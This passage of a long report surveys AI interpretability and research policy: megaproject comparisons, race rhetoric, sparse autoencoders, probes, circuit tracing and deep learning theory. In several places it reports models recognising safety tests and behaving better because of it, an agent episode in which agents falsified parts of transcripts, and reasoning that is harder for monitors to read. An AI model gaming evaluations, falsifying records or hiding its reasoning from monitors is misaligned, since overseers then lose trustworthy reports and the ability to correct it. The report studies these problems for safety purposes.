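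The last sign of whether a field is ready for a crash programme is how well-informed people act. If scientists at the leading laboratories admit they wouldn't know how to spend a much larger budget, the field probably isn't ready. When Levin and Maas wrote, no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, which they took as evidence that AGI was still out of reach of a crash programme. The enormous spending since then suggests that companies have changed their minds about building powerful AI, but none has announced comparable spending on understanding it. This is only weak evidence that the research isn't ready, because companies have little reason to pay for knowledge that mostly benefits other people.

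By these tests, the field could use many more teams and much more computing power, but it isn't ready for a single programme with one plan and a deadline. Governments have misjudged this before. From 1983 to 1993, the American military's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas describe as an attempt to build what people would now call AGI. They think the agency had only a very primitive idea of what that would require.

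### Projects with other aims

Several large projects are closer to the proposed one in their aims or their difficulties.

| Project | Aim | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Build an atomic bomb | $22 billion in 2008 dollars | Two working designs |
| US energy research, 1974–2008 | Clean, affordable and reliable energy | $118 billion in 2008 dollars | Less successful, by general agreement |
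| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Read the sequence of human DNA | $5 billion in 2020 dollars | A nearly complete sequence |
| Human Brain Project, 2013–23 | Simulate and understand the human brain | €600 million | Brain atlases and research tools, but no simulated brain |

The energy programme cost more than five times as much as the bomb. Stine explains its weaker record partly by its aims. It was supposed to make energy supplies more varied, cheap enough to sell and easier on the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The government was also the only customer for the atomic bomb, whereas private companies had to choose to use any new energy technology. A project on neural networks would likewise depend on developers choosing to use its results, such as a method for detecting deception, and they may not want to if it delays a product.

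The Human Genome Project had a measurable goal, which was to read the sequence of about three billion chemical letters in human DNA. It took 13 years and cost the equivalent of $400 million a year in 2020 dollars, according to Levin and Maas, which comes to about $1.70 a letter in total. At any point its managers could say how much they had read and roughly what the rest would cost. When they declared it finished in 2003, they had about 92 per cent of the sequence, and other researchers filled in the gaps by 2022.

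Biologists have a complete sequence of the human genome, but they are still working out what much of it does. Developers of neural networks already have the equivalent of that sequence, because they have a perfect record of every weight in their models. They still lack an understanding of what the weights do, which is the part of the work that biologists have found hardest to finish for the genome.

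The European Union's Human Brain Project aimed at that harder part. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a human brain could be simulated within ten years, and in 2013 the EU backed the project, which planned to spend about €1 billion over a decade. In July 2014, less than a year after it began, neuroscientists published an open letter against it, which hundreds of researchers eventually signed. They objected to how its managers made decisions and to a plan that removed much of the research on how the brain produces thought and behaviour. Many also thought far too little was known about the brain to simulate one. The signatories threatened to boycott the project unless it changed.

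In 2015, a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism. The project replaced its leadership structure and shifted to building tools and databases for other scientists. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced detailed maps of the brain and a shared research platform, which scientists still use. Stix (2021), a survey of European AI policy, lists it beside CERN as a possible model for joint work on AI.

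Markram's critics objected mainly to one group's theory taking most of the money before other scientists were convinced by it. That could easily happen with neural networks too, even though they are much easier to record than brains. A public project could guard against it by funding rival approaches and judging them on the same narrow, countable task. For example, it could give every team 100 models, some with hidden faults, and count how many faults each team finds. As with Anthropic's exercise, success with planted faults wouldn't prove a method works on faults that arise by accident, but the test would at least show which methods were failing.

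### How the name came to mean a race

When Hammond borrowed the name in 2023, he was thinking mainly of scientists learning to control something dangerous. In Washington, the name has since come to mean beating China. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that in 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025, Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department later wrote on social media that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*).

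In November 2025 the White House also compared its new Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. Under it, the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data with AI to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. Understanding how AI works is at most a small part of the programme. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), thinks the comparison makes the situation sound both urgent and reassuring. He points out that scientists, soldiers and officials ran the wartime project, while the leading figures in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest.

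Some of those businessmen helped to spread the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon began citing Chinese competition to argue against regulation. The article accepts that some of them sincerely believe in the race, but says they may have misread China's aims. In the 1940s, the Allies similarly feared a German bomb, and only later learned that Germany had been nowhere near building one.

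### Rivals, secrecy and vested interests

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later he joined Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt in opposing a Manhattan Project for AGI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that such a project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce", according to Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*. They expect a rival that saw one country about to gain permanent dominance would sabotage the project first. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

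Levin and Maas see a related danger that a government may start racing only because it thinks the other side is about to. This could happen even if neither government wants domination, and both may be wrong about how close AGI is.

These are objections to a race, and they barely apply to a project that studies existing models and publishes what it learns. China would have no reason to sabotage research that it could read for free. But the objections do apply to Hammond's plan, even though he wants to understand AI, because under it the government would build models far more powerful than any company's in secret data centres. To China, this would look just like an attempt to win the race. The plan would be safer if foreign inspectors could confirm what the data centres were doing, but that would make it much harder to keep the models secret.

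Gibbons also wants to give the government time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. She finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning against letting one person make enormous decisions, such as a president launching missiles or a chief executive releasing a model. But she quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. The government never had to decide whether to sell the atomic bomb to the public, so the Manhattan Project offers very little guidance on whether to hold back a chatbot.

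Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' doubts, and that fear of Germany kept them working after the Germans had given up. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted a petition against using the bomb on Japan, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign on ethical grounds. Martin and Halina also cite the Franck Report, in which physicists in Chicago predicted an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb in the war, but the government used it anyway. A more recent Common Dreams article, *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, is more hopeful and argues that scientists have considerable influence and ought to use it, but the wartime record better supports Martin and Halina.

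A project for understanding could repeat this history if the military ran it or if its staff couldn't speak publicly. Secrecy would also damage the research, because other scientists need to be able to check a claim that some method detects deception, and they can't if both the method and the model are classified. Some things, such as the weights of dangerous models, would still have to stay secret. Few of these critics reject large projects as such. The Common Dreams article against a new Manhattan Project ends by endorsing a Manhattan Project to dismantle nuclear weapons, which Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner turned whistleblower, had proposed.

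The Cold War offers another warning, which applies more to a project for understanding than to a race. *Strange Stability* (2026), a review of the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, describes a "doctrine of development without deployment" under which the American government funded years of weapons research. In Wilson's account, experts gained money and power by advising the government and campaigning for arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private.

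A public research project combined with a release pause would also be development without deployment. Companies would keep building models they couldn't sell, and researchers would have secure funding until someone decided that the models were understood well enough. The researchers would be the obvious people to ask, but saying yes might end their funding, and those who also advised the companies would have a reason to say yes too soon. The government could reduce both temptations by giving the decision to people whose income didn't depend on it, though such people might be hard to find in a field this small.

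## How far the inside of a trained network can be read

To find out what happens inside a model, researchers usually start with its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes a particular piece of text. A model's weights stay the same once training ends, but its activations change with every word. The tax network has one neuron, *h*, whose activation is taxable income multiplied by a constant, but most neurons in a language model are much harder to describe.

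### Why one neuron can respond to several things

In OpenAI's 2023 experiment on GPT-2, GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote an explanation of the neuron. It then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activations on other text, and the explanation's score measured how closely the guesses followed the real values. About 1,000 explanations, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

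GPT-4 may have missed some simple explanations, but many neurons also seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, calls the phenomenon "puzzling". The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

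Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose they have to store three concepts: French, medicine and computer code. Each concept gets a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

French = (1, 0), medicine = (−0.5, 0.87), code = (−0.5, −0.87).

We can read how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the results. A French text sets the neurons to (1, 0), so the readings for French, medicine and code are (1, −0.5, −0.5). Setting the negative readings to zero, as the "max" does in the tax network, leaves (1, 0, 0), which is exactly right because French is the only one of the three concepts present.

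A French text about medicine sets the neurons to the sum of the French and medicine directions, (0.5, 0.87). The readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1), or (0.5, 0.5, 0) if the negative one is set to zero. They show the right concepts, but at half strength. If the text also contains code, the three directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

These errors matter little if the concepts are rare. If each one appears in 1 per cent of texts, independently of the others, about 2.9 per cent of texts contain exactly one and only 0.03 per cent contain two or more. The readings are therefore wrong in about one in a hundred of the texts that contain any of the concepts. If each concept appeared in half of all texts, half of all texts would contain two or more, and the network would perform better if it stored only two.

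The first neuron has an activation of 1 for French and −0.5 for both medicine and code, so a researcher who looked only at that neuron couldn't tell medicine from code. The information about the three is spread across both neurons.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks and found that they stored concepts in superposition. Larger networks would have room for many more concepts, because a space with thousands of dimensions has a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. But the experiment only suggests that large networks use superposition.

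### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing the concepts in advance. For several years their favourite tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. If *x* is the set of activations at one point in the model, the sparse autoencoder computes

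f = max(0, W·x + b), and then x̂ = D·f + d.

Here *f* is a list of numbers called features, usually much longer than *x*, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild *x* from them. Training sets *W*, *b*, *D* and *d* to make this total as small as possible, on average over many texts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size. (Each feature's direction in *D* has a length of 1. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the features tiny and the directions long.)

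For the French text, the features (1, 0, 0) rebuild the activations exactly, with a penalty of λ. The features (2, 1, 1) also rebuild them exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but their penalty is 4λ. Training therefore favours the description that contains only French. The sparse autoencoder does less well on the French medical text. If it uses the readings (0.5, 0.5, 0) as its features, it rebuilds activations of half the right size, and the error is 0.25.

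Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Anthropic listed over 30 million features this way. Such a list can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show that the model uses them. It may also be incomplete, since it omits anything the sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field who works at Anthropic, warning that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

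Features that are easy to label don't prove that a sparse autoencoder has found what a network learned. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and automated tests rated the features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A Google DeepMind researcher questions the theory behind the method in a personal essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. If some of what a network does doesn't consist of features, a better sparse autoencoder won't find it.

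### Linear probes and circuit tracing

A linear probe looks for one property that the researcher has chosen. To build a probe for harmful requests, for example, a researcher collects requests labelled harmful or harmless, records the model's activations on each, and fits the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the request is harmful.

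In the two-neuron example, a probe for French needs only the first neuron and a threshold of 0.25. That neuron's activation is 1 for a text that involves only French, 0.5 for a French text that also involves either medicine or code, and zero or lower for texts with no French. The probe fails only when all three concepts are present.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering the model, which means pushing its activations along the probe's direction, and checking whether its behavior changes. They also need reliable labels, because a deception probe trained on staged lies might detect the staging rather than the deception.

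Circuit tracing follows the steps from a particular input to a particular answer. In the tax network, an income of 30,000 adds 0.59 to the estimated tax and an allowance of 10,000 subtracts 0.20, which leaves 0.39. A language model has far more steps, and its neurons rarely have such clear roles. So researchers build a substitute that imitates parts of the model using features like those from a sparse autoencoder, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones.

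*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When the researchers asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to Austin. They then replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence about how the model reached its answer, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the effect they predicted.

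But the researchers found the traces satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each trace also covers only one prompt, so researchers can't use a trace of how a model finds the capital of Texas to predict how it will act during a week of unsupervised programming.

### Tests against simpler methods

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. The task was to detect harmful requests, including kinds that the detector hadn't seen in training. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar kinds. A probe limited to one sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

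Researchers at Stanford got similar results on AxBench, a set of tests of how well different methods detect and steer concepts. The Stanford linguist Chris Potts, who helped create AxBench, notes in *Methodological disaster zone* that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple methods.

Both comparisons somewhat favour the simpler methods because people already knew which concept they wanted to find and had examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples, which could make it more useful for finding an unknown fault. But a developer that wants to monitor a known danger would do better to start with a linear probe.

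### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from Anthropic that also doesn't need labelled examples. One copy of the model turns activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but the information has to pass through text instead of a short list of features.

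Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one test, the model had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It refused on ethical grounds and did not mention that the situation might be a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed the model recognising a test more than 5 per cent of the time, though in most of them its written reasoning almost never mentioned this.

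A tester who read only the model's reasoning would have missed this. However, training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activations, whether or not they are true, so a description might include a plausible detail that isn't in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it.

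Anthropic researchers have also recently looked for patterns larger than single features. In April 2026 they reported finding representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influenced what it wrote, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's posts. Anthropic's July 2026 paper on a "global workspace" is named after a cognitive science theory that the brain has a small central store of information that many specialised processes can use. If language models have something similar, monitoring could focus on that store, though it would miss any harmful behaviour that didn't depend on it.

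### Why DeepMind and Anthropic changed their priorities

Both companies' interpretability teams once hoped to take a network apart and explain all of it. DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote that they now choose problems that matter directly for developing AGI safely and where their skills give them an advantage. They measure progress by testing their methods on practical tasks with today's models.

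They had been disappointed with the older approach. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes their view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working in complicated settings and reasoning at length. A method that explains one word of output may not help much when an agent has written thousands of words and run hundreds of commands.

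Their main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, but the model had often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this recognition. When they steered the model away from it, some of the misbehaviour came back. They could tell that the perfect score was misleading without understanding most of the network. Nanda also opened *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's new approach, with this case.

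Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research on how models think and how training shapes them.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Developers increasingly need interpretability to explain misbehaviour and catch it during training and use. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors will have to read the activations if more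 of the thinking happens only there.

Henry's account of the Hugging Face investigation shows how far practice lags behind. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

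Henry concludes that the model seemed unreadable because nobody had looked inside it. This is a fair criticism of the investigation, but he also accepts that the tools for studying such episodes are still at an early stage. With access to the model, investigators might have been able to check whether the agents recognised at the time that they were attacking a real company, but they would have had little chance of reconstructing everything that led to the attack.

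DeepMind and Anthropic both have large budgets and access to the best models, but both have decided not to make a full explanation of a trained network their main goal. DeepMind's team thinks its new approach is more promising, and Anthropic's sees more urgent work to do. Neither company has shown that a full explanation is impossible, but their decisions are a bad sign for any plan to withhold new models until someone has one.

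### Cammarata's claim that networks are already readable

On 15 October 2026, seven weeks before Lindsey's announcement, Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and helped run the 2023 neuron study while at OpenAI. He now thinks that he and most of the field misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons have one main meaning.

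He starts with a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network from 2014. In 2020 he and other researchers had presented the neuron as a textbook case of mixing unrelated concepts, because it responded to both cats and cars. When he looked at the images again, he noticed that cats' faces and the fronts of cars seen at an angle share a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces, the corners of pool tables and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he clarified in a revision on 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

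Cammarata thinks a neuron starts with one meaning and then branches out into related ones during training, a pattern he calls "recursive generalization". One neuron in a language model responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they had nothing in common. Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the web addresses, he found words containing "pr".

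He also has figures for whole models. His 2023 project had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. (That is about 5,200 neurons, more than the 1,000 that scored 0.8, because it uses a lower pass mark.) With the help of current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model with open weights, his preliminary estimates are:

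| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each side, called a pole, may have its own meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures and Cammarata's claim that he found similar results in models with up to a trillion or more weights. Cammarata also argues that each neuron researchers understand helps them understand its neighbours, so explaining a whole network might be easier than finding only the parts involved in deception. He describes the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs as highly speculative.

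The V shape is good evidence for his reading of that neuron, because it explains why the neuron responds to a pool table and not to a snail. Other labels are less convincing. He describes one neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. A description that specific might capture what the neuron does, or it might fit only the few examples someone saw. Researchers could test each description by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new text, as OpenAI did in 2023.

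The estimates depend less on sample size than on what counts as one meaning. With 500 neurons, chance would usually move an estimate of 70 per cent by no more than about four percentage points, but a broad enough label can cover almost anything. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still mix different concepts. Mowshowitz points out that the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent don't measure the same thing. They come from different models, and the 2023 study counted accurate predictions of a neuron's activations, whereas the new one counts neurons with one main function.

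Even if the 90 per cent figure is right, the remainder is large. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. Two to four per cent of those poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000, and a dangerous mechanism might need only a few.

Even if we knew what every neuron responds to, we still wouldn't know how neurons work together. Nanda gives the example of a neuron that responds to pointed objects but becomes part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point in the 1970s about a chess program that tended to get its queen out early, though no line of its code contained that rule. The tendency came from everything else the program did. Similarly, a network might tend to deceive without having a specific neuron for deception.

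This helps explain why experts' estimates of how much anyone understands differ so much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. He and Cammarata could both be roughly right if most neurons are easy to label but almost nobody can say how they combine to produce behaviour. Potts is more dismissive and calls the essay little more than a hunch.

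Some of the warmest praise came from people at OpenAI, one of whom wrote that it might be "a major moment in scientific history". OpenAI had been discussing buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A company that might buy Goodfire isn't a neutral judge, though the praise could still be right. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the technical paper with the detailed results had not appeared when he published it.

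His evidence does weaken one argument for giving up on full explanations. If networks mostly don't represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons, researchers can study the neurons directly and may not need sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. They would still have to show that their labels for the neurons let them predict what a model will do.

### What a developer could certify today

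Behavioural tests can still be informative when models recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a recent study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Even so, models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use.

Interpretability can support some of the claims that a developer might want to make before releasing a model, but not the broadest ones:

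| Claim | Support from present tools |
|---|---|
| A monitor detects a known kind of harmful request | Good, if the developer has measured its errors on realistic examples |
| A particular fault has a particular cause | Good in some cases, if changing the cause removes the fault |
| Good test results don't depend on the model recognising the test | Partial: researchers can suppress the recognition they find, but may not find all of it |
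| The model will behave well through long, unsupervised tasks | Weak: most methods explain single steps |
| The model has no dangerous tendency that nobody has thought of | None |

The last two claims matter most for a powerful agent, and the last one matters most for open weights. A safety case for a closed model could rely on the first three and use monitoring and restrictions to cover some of the rest.

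Amodei's target for 2027, that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems, falls between the third claim and the last. It requires knowing what share of problems the tools would catch, but not a full explanation. If auditors found 36 of 40 planted faults, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate on such faults would run from 76 to 97 per cent. Nobody can calculate the same figure for accidental faults, because nobody knows how many there are.

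Anthropic will probably miss the target unless progress speeds up a lot. It has already used its tools to find problems that ordinary testing missed, including in models it was about to release, which is progress since 2025. But the work its team now favours could take until mid-2028 to produce useful results, and none of the published results comes close to showing that the tools catch most problems in a frontier model.

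Outside researchers may soon have better evidence. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026, and that Goodfire's researchers are to analyse the insides of its models, mainly to monitor training runs and find faults in them. Developers can already repeat important safety tests with test recognition suppressed, and keep a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident so that investigators can examine it. A regulator could require both without waiting for the researchers' results.

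## What the theory of deep learning can predict

A developer that works out how one model produces its answers may have to start again with the next. A theory of deep learning would also apply to models nobody has trained yet. So far, though, researchers can predict little about such models beyond their average error.

### Networks that memorise random labels

One of the oldest puzzles in deep learning is why large networks do well on data they haven't seen. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made it much harder to ignore in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with one picked at random, so one cat might be labeled "ship" and the next "frog". Then they trained ordinary image-recognition networks on these labels without changing the training settings.

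The labels were random, so there was no pattern to learn, but a network with about 1.6 million weights still learned all 50,000 of them. Training took only somewhat longer than usual. On new images the network scored 9.78 per cent, no better than guessing, while the same network trained on the true labels scored about 86 per cent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, another network learned 95 per cent of about a million random labels.

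Older theories explained success on new data by limits on what a model can fit. A straight line can't pass close to 50 random points, so if it passes close to 50 real ones, they probably follow a trend. One version of this idea uses a number R, called the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. When there are two categories, the theory guarantees with high probability that

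error on new data ≤ error on training data + R + a small correction.

For networks that can fit any labels, R is close to 1. The formula then guarantees only that the error is at most about 100 per cent, which is true of every model.

Two other explanations also had problems. One was that a trained model changes little when someone swaps a single training example, but the usual measure of this ignores the labels, so it can't distinguish the network that learned to recognise cats from the one that memorised noise. The other was that techniques such as a penalty on large weights discourage complicated solutions. But when Zhang and colleagues switched off two of these techniques, accuracy on new images fell only from 89 to 86 per cent.

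The experiment leaves open whether anyone can explain networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a later analysis, concludes that a network does well on new data even though the range of functions it can represent isn't simple. Any explanation therefore has to include the data and how training leads to one of the many solutions that fit.

A model with two weights shows how training makes that choice. Suppose it computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, in which both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. The weights 1 and 1 fit this example, and so do 10 and −8. Training on this example changes both weights by equal amounts, so weights that start at 0 and 0 end at 1 and 1, while weights that start at 9 and −9 end at 10 and −8. If the inputs are then 1 and 0, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 10.

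For linear models like this one, mathematicians can prove that training that starts from zero weights finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Nobody has an equally precise result for deep networks in general. This matters for safety because a large network could fit all its training examples by being honest, or by being honest only when it detects a test. No theory can yet predict which of the two a training run will produce.

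### Double descent

In many cases, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises once the model is large enough to fit the noise in its training data, then falls again as the model grows further. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Statisticians used to expect only the first fall and the rise.

It also occurs in linear models, where researchers can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose a model has *p* weights, one for each of *p* random inputs, and learns from 100 examples with noisy answers. If training picks the smallest weights that fit best, the average error due to noise, as a multiple of the noise, is p/(99 − p) when *p* is less than 99 and 100/(p − 101) when *p* is greater than 101.

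| Number of weights | Error due to noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

When a model has about as many weights as examples, very few solutions fit the data, and fitting the noise may require enormous weights. With 1,000 weights, many solutions fit, and the one with the smallest weights overall spreads the effect of the noise thinly across them. The table leaves out errors from missing a real pattern, so it doesn't show that bigger models are always better.

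Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, considers double descent an important insight into why large networks succeed. But Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that turning such work into practical guidance for realistic settings would be a major advance, which means it hasn't happened yet.

### Infinitely wide networks

Physicists can describe a gas without following each molecule, because the averages become simple when there are enough molecules. Theorists use a similar trick with networks by supposing that each layer has infinitely many neurons. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the main equation:

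f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

Here *f* is the network's output for an input *x*, θ is the list of the network's weights, and θ₀ is that list before training. The symbol ∇f is a list of slopes, each showing how much the output changes when one weight changes slightly. The equation multiplies each slope by how much its weight has changed and adds up the results.

The tax network from the start of this report shows when the equation is accurate. With its starting weights of 1, 0 and 0.1, an income of 30,000 and an allowance of 10,000, its output is 0.3 and the slopes are 0.3, 0.1 and 3. After one training step, the equation gives an output of 0.391, which matches the real one. By the end of training, the equation gives 0.66 while the real output is about 0.39, because the weights have moved too far for the starting slopes to remain accurate.

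In an extremely wide network with the usual starting weights, each weight barely changes during training, because many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. A linear approximation of the network around its starting weights therefore stays accurate throughout training, and learning becomes a kind of linear regression. Mathematicians can solve this regression and use the network's design and the data's structure to predict how well the network will do on new data.

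In this infinite-width approximation, the activations for a given input hardly change during training, so the network doesn't learn features. Real networks do learn useful internal features, such as the ones for Texas that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude, so the theory often overestimates how many examples they need.

Theorists have since found another version in which features do develop. They divide the last layer's starting weights by the network's width instead of its square root (by 10,000 instead of 100 for a network 10,000 neurons wide). The weights then have to move further to produce the same output. This version is harder to solve, but with matching adjustments elsewhere, the best training step size stays nearly the same as networks get wider. Engineers can therefore find it on a small model and use it on a large one, which saves a lot of money but doesn't help predict what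 the large model will do.

### The Chinchilla formula

Scaling laws have been more useful for forecasting. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over all tokens. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in training. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little training. *A* and *B* set the size of those terms,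 and α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. With the published α of 0.34, doubling the number of weights reduces the second term by 21 per cent.

The researchers used their results to predict that DeepMind had made an earlier model, Gopher, too large for the amount of data. The same computing power would be better spent on a model a quarter of the size with about four times the data. They then trained that model, called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. With the published constants, the formula gives

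L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.94, or about 7. On average, the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

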